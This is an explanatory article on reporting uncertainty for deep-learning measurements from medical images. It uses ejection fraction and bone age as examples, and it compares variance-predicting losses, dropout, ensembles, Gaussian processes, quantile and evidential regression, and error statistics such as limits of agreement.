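# Uncertainty in Deep Learning Measurements from Medical Images: Reporting Accuracy and Variance Quality Together

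## Why does a measurement made by an imaging model need an uncertainty as well as a value?

Medical image regression estimates a continuous quantity, such as an age or a volume, from a medical image. The estimate now usually comes from a deep neural network, a program with many layers of adjustable weights that learns from images people have already annotated with the answer. Unlike classification, which assigns a label such as "fracture" or "no fracture", regression produces a number that clinicians can use like any other measurement, for example by comparing it with last year's value or with the cut-off for a treatment.

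A simple case is bone age, a measure of how mature a child's skeleton looks, which a model can estimate in months from an X-ray of the hand. In *Recalibration of Aleatoric and Epistemic Regression Uncertainty in Medical Imaging*, Laves, Ihler and colleagues (2021) worked with 12,811 such images from a public collection (the paper calls them CT scans, but they are X-rays). They also estimated tumour cellularity, the proportion of tissue that is tumour on a scale from 0 to 1, from 2,579 images of breast tissue on microscope slides.

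The third example is the ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the heart's left ventricle that leaves with each beat. A model can estimate it from an echocardiogram, which is an ultrasound video of the heart. The definition is

EF = 1 − (volume after contraction ÷ volume when full),

so a ventricle that holds 120 millilitres when full and 70 after contracting has an ejection fraction of about 42%.

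In each task the model gives a point estimate, one number for one patient's image, and researchers compare it with a reference value. The reference is often a human reading with its own error. For the ejection fraction, an expert traces the wall of the ventricle in two frames of the video, and a second expert, or the same one on another day, would trace it a little differently. The model's error is therefore its distance from the reference value, which may differ from the true value.

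Imaging models that make measurements are close to routine use. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, described a trial in which AI-drafted echocardiogram reports were noninferior to human ones, meaning not worse by more than a margin set in advance. The cardiologists who checked the drafts could not tell which ones the AI had written. But a reader cannot judge from a fluent report with a plausible number how far off that number might be. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Predictive Uncertainty in Medical Image Analysis with Deep Kernel Learning*, complained that most clinical systems built on deep learning could offer only a point estimate, which left physicians to guess how far to trust it. *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* makes the same complaint about models that predict a patient's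 risk of some outcome.

### The average error and the patient in front of the doctor

Developers normally publish an error, but it is an average over a test set, the cases they held back from training. In *The segmentation ceiling*, Farhadi Khouzani, La Plante and colleagues (2026) used a public set of 10,030 echocardiogram videos from Stanford to train several models and test them, with 1,277 of the videos kept for testing. One model's estimates differed from the reference by 4.08 percentage points on average. That figure is useful for comparing models but much less informative about a particular patient, because it mixes videos on which the model was almost exactly right with videos on which it was badly wrong. The range expected to hold about 95% of that model's individual differences ran from 10.2 points below the reference to 10.9 above it.

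*UQMIA* (Gheiji, Elyassirad and colleagues, 2026) states that measures of performance across a population give limited information about the reliability of any one prediction. A clinician who has only these measures lacks an estimate of how reliable the prediction is for the image being read.

Predictive variance is the model's prediction of the expected squared error in its point estimate for one image. Its square root, the predicted standard deviation, is easier to read because it has the same unit as the measurement. One can use it to build a prediction interval, a range meant to contain the patient's reference value with a stated probability. If the errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution centred on zero, the 95% prediction interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard deviations.

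The Gaussian recipe is an assumption about errors, and nothing in it guarantees that 95% of patients will really fall inside. *CUTE-MRI* (2025), which deals with faster MRI scanning, is careful about this. Its method reconstructs 20 versions of the full heart and 20 of the contracted heart, pairs them in every combination, and so obtains 400 ejection fractions for one patient. The standard deviation of those 400 values gives an intuitive measure of uncertainty, but the paper claims no guaranteed coverage for an interval built on it. (Coverage is the share of cases whose reference value falls inside the interval.)

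A prediction interval is easy to confuse with a confidence interval, and papers often print the two close together. A confidence interval describes how precisely a study has estimated a summary figure. Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues report that their model accounted for 80.6% of the variation in reference ejection fractions, with a 95% confidence interval from 78.3% to 82.6%. That narrow range describes the uncertainty in the model's score on the whole test set, not in any one patient's ejection fraction.

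The model's average signed error can be estimated much more precisely than its error on a single video. Its estimates were 0.34 points too high on average. The individual errors had a standard deviation of about 5.4 points, so with 1,277 videos the standard error of that average is 5.4 ÷ √1277, or about 0.15 points. The 95% confidence interval for the average therefore extends roughly 0.3 points either side, while the 95% interval for an individual measurement extends more than 10. Testing on four times as many videos would halve the confidence interval for the average but would not change the spread of individual errors.

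### An ejection fraction of 42% and a threshold of 35%

Near a treatment cut-off, a measurement error can change what happens to the patient. The US medical device regulator shares this concern. For example, doctors use an ejection fraction cut-off of 35% when deciding whether to implant a cardioverter-defibrillator, a device that monitors the heart rhythm and delivers an electrical pulse when the rhythm becomes dangerous.

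The American guideline, as Guideline Central's *ACC AHA Heart Failure Guidelines 2022 Update* (2022) reproduces it, recommends the device at an ejection fraction of 35% or less, subject to further conditions. The patient must have mild to moderate symptoms despite long-term medication, must be at least 40 days past any heart attack, and must have a reasonable prospect of living more than a year. American College of Cardiology's *ICD Therapy for Primary Prevention in HFrEF* (2024) lists this among the strongest class of recommendation. (A separate rule, with a lower cut-off, covers patients without symptoms after a heart attack.)

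The 35% ejection fraction threshold for defibrillators still applied in August 2026, when the European Society of Cardiology (2026) reported a trial in 353 patients with scarred heart muscle and ejection fractions of 36–50%. Sudden cardiac death or a serious rhythm disturbance occurred in 7.8% of those with a defibrillator and 9.2% of those with a device that only monitors, which was not a statistically significant difference. So a patient at 34% might well receive a defibrillator, while a similar patient at 42% ordinarily would not.

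Suppose, then, that a model estimates 42%. If its errors for this patient are Gaussian and centred on zero, the chance that the true value lies below the threshold is

P(true value < 35) = Φ((35 − 42) ÷ σ),

where σ is the standard deviation and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve to the left of a point. With σ = 3, the threshold is 2.33 standard deviations below the estimate and the chance is about 1%. With σ = 8, it is only 0.875 standard deviations below, and the chance is about 19%. The middle row below uses the 5.4 points found across the Stanford test set.

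| Standard deviation (points) | 95% prediction interval | Chance that the true value is below 35% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 36.1% to 47.9% | about 1% |
| 5.4 | 31.4% to 52.6% | about 10% |
| 8 | 26.3% to 57.7% | about 19% |

The point estimate is the same in every row. A cardiologist who saw only "42%" could not know which row applied.

A 19% chance does not justify implanting a defibrillator, but a large standard deviation is a reason to repeat the measurement or use another method. The American Heart Association's *2022 AHA/ACC/HFSA Guideline for the Management of Heart Failure* (2022) already advises repeating the measurement when a treated patient is a candidate for a device, and using another method such as MRI when echocardiography is inadequate. Gheiji and colleagues also note that a wrong measurement with low reported uncertainty gives no sign that it needs checking.

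The calculation assumes that errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. In a real case, large errors may be more common than that curve predicts, and the average error may not be zero in the range that matters. The Stanford model, for example, was nearly unbiased overall but tended to overestimate low ejection fractions. The term "true value" is also slightly imprecise, because the trials behind the threshold chose patients by measured ejection fraction, which has its own error.

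According to Mills and Singh's summary in *Top Things to Know* (2026), a June 2026 consensus definition of heart failure moves away from fixed numerical thresholds for classifying the disease, partly because they made too little allowance for differences between imaging methods. The new European guideline extends the "reduced" ejection fraction category up to 50%, but keeps 35% as the threshold for considering a resynchronisation pacemaker, which coordinates the heart's contraction (Guideline Central, 2026). It also calls for a fresh measurement before the implant.

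### Noise in the image and gaps in the training data

The two standard deviations in the example could have different causes. Researchers divide predictive uncertainty into an aleatoric part, which comes from the data, and an epistemic part, which comes from the limits of what the model has learned.

When speckle hides part of the ventricle's wall in an echocardiogram, several tracings of that wall are defensible, and each gives a somewhat different ejection fraction. This uncertainty is aleatoric, because more training videos would not make the recording any clearer. Laves and colleagues give sensor noise and motion artefacts as typical sources. Disagreement between the experts who supply the reference values is another source.

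A model can be uncertain about a sharp X-ray of a child's hand if the hand has an unusual pattern of growth that hardly appears in the training set. This uncertainty is epistemic, and training on more images of similar hands would reduce it. Wu and colleagues, who worked on bone age, wrote that high uncertainty typically means the training data contain few similar cases, and suggested that it should prompt the physician to look more closely.

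Laves and colleagues add the aleatoric and epistemic variances to get the predictive variance. For example, an aleatoric standard deviation of 4 points and an epistemic one of 3 give a total variance of 16 + 9 = 25, so the combined standard deviation is 5 points, not 7.

*Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* argues that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty matters to clinicians, even though they have to act on the total, and objects that most clinical systems merge the two into one score. It describes aleatoric uncertainty as a risk that clinicians cannot remove and have to manage, while epistemic uncertainty calls for more data, an expert's opinion, or not letting the machine decide. This seems a little too simple for imaging, because a second scan may well remove the aleatoric uncertainty caused by blur, even though more training cases would not.

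Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty are also hard to separate in practice. One of the models that Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues trained produced larger standard deviations for patients with low ejection fractions. Those patients are scarce in the Stanford data, which suggests epistemic uncertainty, but they are also harder to assess, which suggests aleatoric uncertainty. Readers cannot tell from the standard deviation alone which kind caused the increase.

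### An uncertainty can itself be wrong

Reporting a standard deviation with the estimate helps only if the standard deviation is reliable. Calibration is the agreement between predicted uncertainty and observed error, and researchers have several metrics for it. Two ways a standard deviation can be unreliable are easy to understand without these metrics.

A model can be accurate yet report variances that are too small. The model just mentioned, which gave a variance for every video, had an average error of 4.49 points, close to the 4.08 of its simpler counterpart. Its intervals of plus or minus two standard deviations should have contained about 95% of the reference values, but they contained only 74%. Some 330 of the 1,277 test videos therefore fell outside their intervals, when only about 60 should have. The average error doesn't reveal this problem because it is calculated without the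 variance.

If the errors are Gaussian and the model understates every standard deviation by the same factor, coverage of 74% implies that the real standard deviations are about 1.8 times the stated ones. For the patient measured at 42%, the standard deviation would then be about 5.3 points instead of the reported 3, and the chance of a true value below 35% would be about 9%, not the 1% the clinician would have calculated.

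The other failure is a variance that is right on average but the same for everyone. Attaching the test-set limits of roughly plus or minus 10 points to every new estimate produces this without any special model. In the Stanford test, 94.7% of cases fell within those limits, so they describe the group as a whole well.

If half the patients have clear scans with a standard deviation of 3 points and the other half have poor scans with a standard deviation of 8, the average variance is (9 + 64) ÷ 2 = 36.5. A model that reported a standard deviation of 6 for everybody would therefore be about right on average. Its 95% intervals would contain the true value for practically all of the patients with clear scans and about 86% of those with poor ones, or about 93% overall, which is close to the intended 95%. But at an estimate of 42%, the model would give every patient a 12% chance of a true value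 below the threshold, when the correct figure is 1% for clear scans and 19% for poor ones. A clinician could not use it to decide whose scan to repeat. That decision requires a heteroscedastic variance, meaning one that differs from image to image, and it has to be larger for the images that are harder to measure.

Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues tried Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the network repeatedly with some of its connections switched off at random and takes the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty. The spread was much too small, nearly constant from patient to patient, and uncorrelated with the actual error. Multiplying it by a suitable constant could have corrected the intervals' average width, but a clear recording and a murky one would still have received intervals of almost the same width.

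## How does a neural network produce a variance alongside its estimate?

A regression network normally has one output, the estimate, and the most direct way to get a variance is to add a second output. No one can provide training labels for this second output. A radiologist can give a bone age for each X-ray, but not the variance of the model's error on it, so the network has to learn the variance from its own errors.

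Nix and Weigend, in *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, worked out a way to do this in the mid-1990s. They assumed that the reference value y comes from a Gaussian distribution whose mean μ and variance σ² both depend on the input, and they trained a network to output both. (The mean μ serves as the point estimate.) Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Their loss was the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, or NLL, which is minus the logarithm of the probability density that the predicted distribution gives to the reference value. For one case, and leaving out a constant, it is

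L = ½ [ (y − μ)² ÷ σ² + log σ² ].

If the loss consisted only of the squared error divided by the variance, the network could lower it by predicting a very large variance for every case. The log term prevents this because it rises with the variance. If an ejection fraction estimate is 6 points off, a standard deviation of 3 gives a loss of 3.10, one of 6 gives 2.29, and one of 12 gives 2.61. The loss is lowest when the variance equals the squared error. Each image has only one error, but a network tends to give similar outputs for similar images, so in effect it learns their average squared error.

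A variance must be positive, but the last layer of a network can output any number, so most implementations have the network predict s = log σ². The loss becomes ½ [ (y − μ)² e^(−s) + s ], and the variance, e^s, is always positive. Laves and colleagues do this to avoid dividing by a variance of zero. Dai, Li and Cheng, in *Semi-Supervised Deep Regression with Uncertainty Consistency and Variational Model Ensembling*, use the same loss for ejection fractions from echocardiograms to avoid negative variances.

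The method needs only one forward pass (one run of the image through the network). On artificial data whose noise Nix and Weigend had set themselves, 94.6% of errors on new examples fell within two predicted standard deviations, close to the 95.4% expected for an exact Gaussian. On recordings of a laser's intensity, the share was 94.9% for the training data but only 88.0% for new data.

The laser recordings contained very little noise, so most of the predicted variance reflected the network's imperfect fit. Researchers usually call this output the aleatoric variance. The name is convenient but not quite accurate, because the output covers training errors from any cause. It leaves out the extra uncertainty about an image unlike anything in the training set, since the network has made no errors on such images to learn from.

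### How the variance can spoil the estimate

Networks learn by gradient descent. After each batch of cases, the training program changes the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. How strongly a case pulls on its own estimate depends on the derivative

∂L/∂μ = (μ − y) ÷ σ².

With the ordinary squared-error loss, the gradient with respect to the predicted mean μ is μ − y, so the largest errors affect training most. The negative log-likelihood (NLL) divides this gradient by the predicted variance.

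Giving less weight to cases with high predicted variance helps when a recording is so unclear that its reference value is unreliable, and Nix and Weigend saw this "weighted regression" as a benefit. But early in training, a large error may only mean that the network has not yet learned that sort of case, and the loss does not distinguish between the two situations. The predicted variance rises to match the error, which reduces the case's influence on training, so the error persists. Nix and Weigend had already warned that this leads to poor solutions.

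Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues (2022), in *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks*, trained a network to fit a sine curve with almost no noise. With squared error, the network fit the curve after about 100,000 updates. With the negative log-likelihood (NLL), it still had part of the curve wrong after 10 million. In a simulated task of predicting how an object moves, the NLL network gave a fraction of the cases high variances and largely failed to learn them. These were the most important cases because they captured the physical interactions.

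The medical equivalent might be patients with low ejection fractions, who are scarce and hard to assess. If a network gave them large variances, its errors would at least be flagged, but it could end up less accurate on these patients than it could have been. This is a guess about ejection fraction models, though the mechanism is general.

The variance can also be difficult to train. Yi and Bessa (2025), in *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks*, point out that its gradient has σ⁴ in the denominator. If the network fits a training case almost perfectly, the variance approaches zero and the loss can fall without limit. If the variance becomes very large, its gradient nearly vanishes and learning stalls. Upadhyay, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Likelihood Annealing*, describe gradients that are too flat at the start of training and too steep near the end. They penalise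 both the error and the gap between the error and the predicted standard deviation, starting with large penalties and reducing them during training.

### β-NLL and "faithful" regression

Seitzer and colleagues' remedy, β-NLL, multiplies each case's loss by σ^(2β), where the developer chooses β from 0 to 1. The gradient calculation treats this multiplier as a constant, so the network cannot lower its loss by changing the multiplier. The gradient with respect to the estimate becomes (μ − y) ÷ σ^(2−2β). The table compares two invented videos whose predicted standard deviations match their errors.

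| Loss | Pull from a clear video (error 2, σ = 2) | Pull from a poor video (error 10, σ = 10) |
|---|---|---|
| NLL (β = 0) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| β-NLL with β = 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| β-NLL with β = 1, or squared error | 2 | 10 |

Seitzer and colleagues recommend β = 0.5 as a starting point. In the object-movement task, this setting cut the typical error by two-thirds, to about the level of a network trained on squared error alone. It was statistically tied for the most accurate method on 7 of 12 standard datasets, compared with 5 for the plain NLL.

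But training with squared error, without predicting a variance, tied for best on all 12, so predicting a variance still reduced accuracy somewhat. In estimating depth from photographs, β-NLL was slightly more accurate than the NLL but had a worse log-likelihood, which suggests that its variances were less suitable.

β-NLL can help much more where ordinary training fails. *A Tale of Two Variances* (2026) reports a non-medical dataset on which a network trained on the NLL explained only 16% of the variation in the target. Picking the best of ten training runs raised this to 58%, training for longer raised it to 51%, and switching to β-NLL raised it to 95%.

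Stirn, Wessels and colleagues (2022), in *Faithful Heteroscedastic Regression with Neural Networks*, set a stricter standard. They call a model faithful if its estimates are at least as accurate as those of the same network trained without a variance output. To achieve this, they multiply the gradient for the estimate by the variance, which cancels the loss's division by the variance and restores the plain error. They also stop the variance's gradient from altering the layers that both outputs share. (β-NLL with β = 1 restores the plain error too, but the variance can still reshape the shared layers.) The part of the network that produces the estimate then trains exactly as if the variance output did not exist, so faithfulness is mathematically guaranteed.

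The faithful model was best or tied for best in accuracy on all 11 standard datasets, compared with 7 for β-NLL at 0.5 and 1 for the plain NLL. In one extreme case, the typical error was 0.025 for both the faithful model and the network without a variance, 0.159 for β-NLL and 0.533 for the plain NLL. Among the models that matched the accuracy of the network without a variance, the faithful model also had the best or joint-best calibration on 8 of the 11 datasets. On several datasets, the plain NLL had better-calibrated variances but less accurate estimates. Stirn and colleagues note that Seitzer's group had not checked the calibration of β-NLL.

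The guarantee also means that a faithful model can never be more accurate than its counterpart that doesn't predict a variance. In experiments on predicting how strongly a CRISPR tool reduces a gene's activity, β-NLL was among the most accurate methods on all six datasets, while the faithful model was among them on only three. So down-weighting noisy cases sometimes helps. None of the datasets consisted of medical images.

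Another option is to train the two outputs at different times. Nix and Weigend first trained the estimate on half of the data, then froze it and trained the variance on the other half, so that an overfitted estimate would not make the errors look too small. Finally, they trained everything together. Thirty years later, Yi and Bessa used a similar sequence. Like an earlier group, they found that training both outputs together gave worse estimates and variances than training them separately, even with modified losses.

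There is little medical evidence for β-NLL. *Patch2Loc* (2025) uses it, with β = 0.5, to train a network that predicts where in the brain a patch of a scan came from, and gives the poor solutions reached by NLL training as the reason. In the most relevant test, Farhadi Khouzani and colleagues measured ejection fraction and found a useful but modest correlation of 0.29 between the β-NLL standard deviations and the actual errors.

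The paper calls this model's uncertainty well-calibrated, which is hard to reconcile with the narrow intervals described earlier. The model was also less accurate than the version without a variance, so the conflict remained. Because the comparison was with Monte Carlo dropout, it does not show how the plain NLL would have performed.

### Asking several networks

All the methods so far train one network and treat its weights as fixed. But many other settings of the weights would fit the training images about equally well, and they may give different estimates for a new image. The spread of these estimates is a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and Monte Carlo dropout can estimate it with relatively little computation.

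Dropout, the random switching-off of connections, began as a training technique that discourages the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Developers normally turn it off when training ends, but here they leave it on for N passes of the same image. Each pass n gives its own estimate μₙ and variance σₙ². The final estimate is the average μ̄, and the variance, in the form that Laves and colleagues use, is

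predictive variance = (1/N) Σ (μₙ − μ̄)² + (1/N) Σ σₙ².

The spread of the estimates is the epistemic part of the predictive variance, and the average of the predicted variances is the aleatoric part. Suppose five passes give ejection fractions of 40, 43, 41, 44 and 42%, with predicted variances that average 16. The mean estimate is 42% and the squared deviations from it average 2, so the predictive variance is 18 and the standard deviation is about 4.2 points. A developer who reported only the spread would give a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which leaves out the noise in the image.

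The method makes the strong assumption that randomly thinned copies of one network are a fair sample of the networks that the data would support. The developer chooses how many connections to switch off and in which layers, and a dropout rate of zero would give an epistemic variance of zero however few training images there were.

Two medical studies reached opposite conclusions about whether the variance from dropout tracks the error. Wu and colleagues placed dropout throughout a network for bone age and made 50 passes, and images with larger variances tended to have larger errors. In the ejection fraction study, the spread was unrelated to the error. The dropout layer the paper describes sat just before the final output, so every pass used the same features and differed only in how it combined them. The study also had no variance output to go with the dropout, so its result is a fair criticism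 of adding dropout as an afterthought but a weak criticism of the full method. The two studies had different tasks, so dropout placement may not fully explain the disagreement.

Deep ensembles get their variety from training instead. A developer trains several networks of the same design from different random starting weights and applies the formula above to their outputs. Gheiji and colleagues point out that this needs no special layers or losses. Ensembles commonly use five networks, which requires five rounds of training as well as five forward passes per image.

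*Reliable uncertainty quantification for 2D/3D anatomical landmark localization using multi-output conformal prediction* (2025) cites earlier work arguing that ensembles generally do better than dropout because their members are less alike. Some ensembles save a lot of computation by sharing layers among their members. In a study of retinal disease screening, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) trained five final classification layers on one fixed feature extractor. But if the extractor misses something in the image, all five members miss it.

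The same is true of a full ensemble, though less obviously. If every reference value in the training set came from a hospital that traces the ventricle too large, five networks will produce similar estimates that are all wrong in the same direction, and the epistemic variance will be small. Averaging also doesn't repair the damage from training on the NLL, which is how the networks in both dropout and ensembles are usually trained. Stirn and colleagues got significant improvements by using their faithful training in both methods.

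*Confidence Matters* (2026) combines ensembles, dropout and test-time augmentation, which analyses several slightly altered copies of the same image, to measure the heart from MRI. Its network outlines the heart rather than estimating the ejection fraction directly, so each repetition gives a new outline, and the outlines give a distribution of ejection fractions. It assesses the precision of the measurements using people scanned twice, which is a good choice because repeat scans show how much a measurement varies when the patient hasn't changed.

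### Measuring how familiar an image is

Repeated passes through the network take time. For 1,424 bone-age X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout took Wu and colleagues 1,777 seconds, or about 1.2 seconds per image. Their method needed one pass per image and took 43 seconds for the whole set.

That method, deep kernel learning, replaces the network's last layer with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the value for a new case from its similarity to cases it has already seen. The simplest example has a single training image. Let v be the variance before seeing any data, k the similarity between the new image and the training image (at most v), and r the variance of the noise in the reference values. The variance of the new prediction is then

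v − k² ÷ (v + r).

If v = 400 and r = 100, in squared months, a new image identical to the training image has k = 400, and its variance falls to 80. The variance is 320 for an image with half that similarity (k = 200) and stays at 400 for one with no similarity (k = 0). Adding the noise variance r gives predictive standard deviations of about 13, 20 and 22 months. With thousands of training images, the formula uses matrices, but the variance still grows as the new image becomes less similar to them.

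Comparing X-rays pixel by pixel is unreliable, because moving a hand slightly to the left changes nearly every pixel. Wu and colleagues therefore use a convolutional network, the usual kind for images, to reduce each X-ray to 50 numbers, which the Gaussian process then compares. An exact Gaussian process would be too slow, because its computing time grows with the cube of the number of training images, so theirs summarises the training set with a much smaller number of learned reference points.

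*BoneAgeTW2* (2026) reports that the bone ages in this collection run from 1 to 228 months. Wu and colleagues describe the children as under five, which must be a mistake, since one of their example images has a bone age of 180 months. An ordinary output layer gave a root mean squared error (the square root of the average squared error) of 12.1 months, and the Gaussian process gave 11.7, so producing a variance did not reduce accuracy here. With additional pre-training, the lowest error was 11.4 months. These results are not outstanding. Wu and colleagues quote errors of 7.8 months for an earlier model and 10.4 for human reviewers, although on a different set of 200 images.

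Wu and colleagues tried two versions of the Gaussian process, which had almost identical accuracy but very different variances. In the better version, the fifth of the images with the smallest variances had an error of 9.5 months, compared with 11.7 months overall. In the other version, the error was larger among the images with small variances. The likely reason, which they take from earlier work, is that the worse version's training objective lets the constant noise r account for most of the uncertainty, so the part that varies between images comes out too small. The better version trains on the Gaussian NLL with both parts added together.

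A table of accuracy figures would not have shown the difference. But the test only measured whether the variances ranked the images correctly, so the result would have been the same even if every standard deviation had been half its proper size.

Deep kernel learning is strongest on unfamiliar images, where the NLL network is weakest. But its Gaussian process, like most, assumes the same noise r for every case, so unlike the NLL network, it can't give a blurred X-ray extra aleatoric variance. And if the network reduces an unusual hand to nearly the same 50 numbers as an ordinary one, the Gaussian process will give both nearly the same variance.

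### Predicting the ends of an interval

The methods above mostly model the error as Gaussian, which can be unsuitable for measurements with natural limits. Tumour cellularity cannot be negative, but a Gaussian with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.05 has a 95% interval that begins below zero. For models that turn one medical image into another, *PULSE* (2026) addresses this by predicting a Beta distribution, which is confined to a fixed range.

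Quantile regression avoids choosing a distribution. Instead of a variance, the network predicts quantiles, such as the value that the reference should fall below 90% of the time. The training loss, known as the pinball loss, charges different prices for errors in different directions. For a quantile α and a predicted value q, the loss is

α (y − q) if y is above q, and (1 − α) (q − y) if it is below.

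With α = 0.9, raising q by one unit lowers the loss by 0.9 for each case above q and raises it by 0.1 for each case below. The total loss is therefore lowest when nine cases lie below q for each one above. A network with outputs for the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles gives a 95% interval in one pass, and the interval can be longer on one side of the estimate than on the other.

In *Deep Quantile Regression for Uncertainty Estimation in Unsupervised and Supervised Lesion Detection*, Akrami, Joshi and colleagues (2022) obtain a variance from quantiles. Their network predicts the median and the 15% quantile for every pixel of a brain scan. In a Gaussian distribution these lie 1.036 standard deviations apart, so a median of 42 and a 15% quantile of 37 would imply a standard deviation of 4.8. This brings back the Gaussian assumption, but training no longer involves dividing by a variance, which avoids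 the variance's tendency to collapse towards zero. Their task was finding lesions, so the results provide little evidence of accuracy in measuring a single quantity such as bone age.

The predicted quantiles can cross, which would put the lower end of an interval above the upper end. Akrami and colleagues reduce this risk by predicting all the quantiles with one network. The quantiles describe only the spread in the training data, so they leave out epistemic uncertainty. Their coverage on new patients is also not guaranteed, so Akrami and colleagues add a conformal correction from a calibration set.

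### One pass for both kinds of uncertainty

Evidential regression is an attempt to get aleatoric and epistemic variance from a single pass of a single network. Where Monte Carlo dropout treats the weights as uncertain, this method treats the mean and the variance of the Gaussian themselves as uncertain. The network outputs four numbers: the estimate and three others, here called ν, a and b, which describe a distribution over possible means and variances (the Normal-Inverse-Gamma distribution). The two kinds of variance are

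aleatoric = b ÷ (a − 1) and epistemic = b ÷ [ν (a − 1)].

The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν, which represents the amount of evidence. The loss combines a likelihood with a penalty for high evidence on cases with large errors. *AGE-Net* (2026) uses the method to grade knee osteoarthritis and recommends it because it captures image-dependent uncertainty without the computation that repeated sampling requires.

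Evidential deep learning is fast, but its separation of aleatoric from epistemic variance is doubtful. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues raise this question in the title of a 2024 paper, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, which *Principled Input-Output-Conditioned Post-Hoc Uncertainty Estimation for Regression Networks* (2025) cites. The formulas give one reason for doubt. Let a = 2. With b = 10 and ν = 1, the aleatoric and epistemic variances are both 10. With b = 16 and ν = 4, they are 16 and 4. The total is 20 either way, and both settings predict exactly the same distribution of reference values, so the likelihood cannot favour one over the other, however much training data there is. The choice between them depends on the penalty, whose strength the developer sets.

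Separating the two kinds is also difficult with the other methods. Yi and Bessa cite a 2024 investigation suggesting that no current method does it reliably. The separation is also hard to check, because a single reference value per image shows the size of an error but not its cause.

Repeated readings of the same image would help test a predicted variance. Yi and Bessa tested their method on photographs of faces whose ages many people had guessed, so the disagreement between guesses gave them a known aleatoric variance. Stirn and colleagues trained one model on clean images and another on the same images with added noise, then recovered the noise by subtracting one predicted variance from the other. A hospital could similarly train one model on several radiologists' individual readings of each X-ray and another on the average of those readings.

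## How should the error of the estimate be reported?

Checking a predicted variance starts with measuring the model's errors. For each test image, the error is the point estimate minus the reference value, e = μ − y. Most papers summarise the errors with some of these numbers:

- bias: the average of e, keeping its sign
- mean absolute error (MAE): the average size of e, ignoring its sign
- root mean squared error (RMSE): the square root of the average of e²
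- R²: 1 − Σe² ÷ Σ(y − ȳ)², where ȳ is the average reference value
- correlation (r): how closely the estimates follow a straight line when plotted against the reference values

R² is 1 for a perfect model, 0 for one that does only as well as giving every patient the average, and negative for one that does worse. The table shows three invented models that estimate the ejection fractions of five patients, whose reference values are 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70%.

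| Model | Estimates (%) | Bias | MAE | RMSE | R² | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38, 48, 58, 68, 78 | +8 | 8 | 8 | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| B | 34, 36, 54, 56, 70 | 0 | 3.2 | 3.6 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| C | 46, 40, 50, 60, 70 | +3.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | 0.74 | 0.90 |

Model A has a perfect correlation although every estimate is 8 points too high. It puts the first patient at 38%, on the wrong side of the 35% threshold for a defibrillator. (Some papers print the square of r and call it R², which would hide the bias as well.)

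Models B and C have the same MAE, but C is exactly right about four patients and 16 points wrong about the one with the weakest heart. C has a higher RMSE because squaring gives large errors more weight. *EchoRisk* (2026), a benchmark for ejection fraction models, ranks entries by MAE and uses RMSE only to break ties. Its organisers consider errors within 5 points acceptable and warn that errors beyond 10 may change treatment, which seems a good reason to give RMSE a larger role.

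R² and r also depend on who is in the test set. If the RMSE is 5 points and the patients' ejection fractions have a standard deviation of 13, R² is 1 − 25/169, or 0.85. If the standard deviation is 7, the same RMSE gives an R² of 1 − 25/49, or 0.49.

The effect appears in real data. In *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders*, Skaf, Fardipour and colleagues (2026) tested an open-source bone-age model called Deeplasia. In the main group of children, its MAE was 6.0 months and its correlation with the readers was 0.98. For those under four, the MAE was 3.8 months, the lowest of any age group, but the correlation was also the lowest, at 0.89, because young children's bone ages differ less from one another.

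### What error to expect for one patient

Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, objected to correlation for these reasons and proposed an alternative now common in medical journals. They calculate the difference between the two methods for each patient, then the mean d and standard deviation s of these differences. The limits of agreement are d ± 1.96s, and about 95% of differences should fall between them if the differences are Gaussian. Two meters that measure how fast people breathe out had a correlation of 0.94, but one could read 80 litres per minute below the other or 76 above it, which Bland and Altman considered clinically unacceptable.

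The error range given earlier for the Stanford ejection fraction model is a pair of these limits. The pilot study *Fully automated artificial intelligence–based echocardiographic analysis substantially reduces workflow time* reports a bias of 0.00 points and an MAE of 3.5 in 40 patients, with limits of agreement of about ±10.4. The AI passed a noninferiority test with a 3-point margin, but the test applied to the average difference, in which positive and negative errors cancel out.

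The limits of agreement are also estimates. Bland and Altman give their standard error as roughly √(3s²/n). With 40 patients and s = 5.3, the standard error is 1.4 points, so the upper limit could plausibly be anywhere from about 7 to 13. Limits can be wide even in large studies. *Clinical Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Imaging* describes an evaluation on more than 14,000 echocardiograms with a bias of −1.8 points and limits of ±14.9.

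The total deviation index is the error that a chosen percentage of patients stay within. Finding it by counting patients avoids the Gaussian assumption. Coverage probability is the percentage of patients whose error is below a chosen maximum, which is different from the coverage of a prediction interval. *Automated quantification of steatosis*, which concerns liver fat, plots the total deviation index against coverage probability, so readers can look up the percentage of patients within whatever maximum error they consider acceptable. The US FDA's guidance, *Technical Performance Assessment of Quantitative Imaging in Radiological Device Premarket Submissions* (2022), gives limits of agreement and the total deviation index as examples of suitable statistics.

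In the pilot study, three-quarters of the patients had errors below 4.6 points, so the 75% total deviation index was 4.6. If the errors had followed a Gaussian distribution with the same standard deviation, the index would have been 6.1. Most errors were therefore smaller than expected under that distribution, and a few large ones must account for much of the standard deviation.

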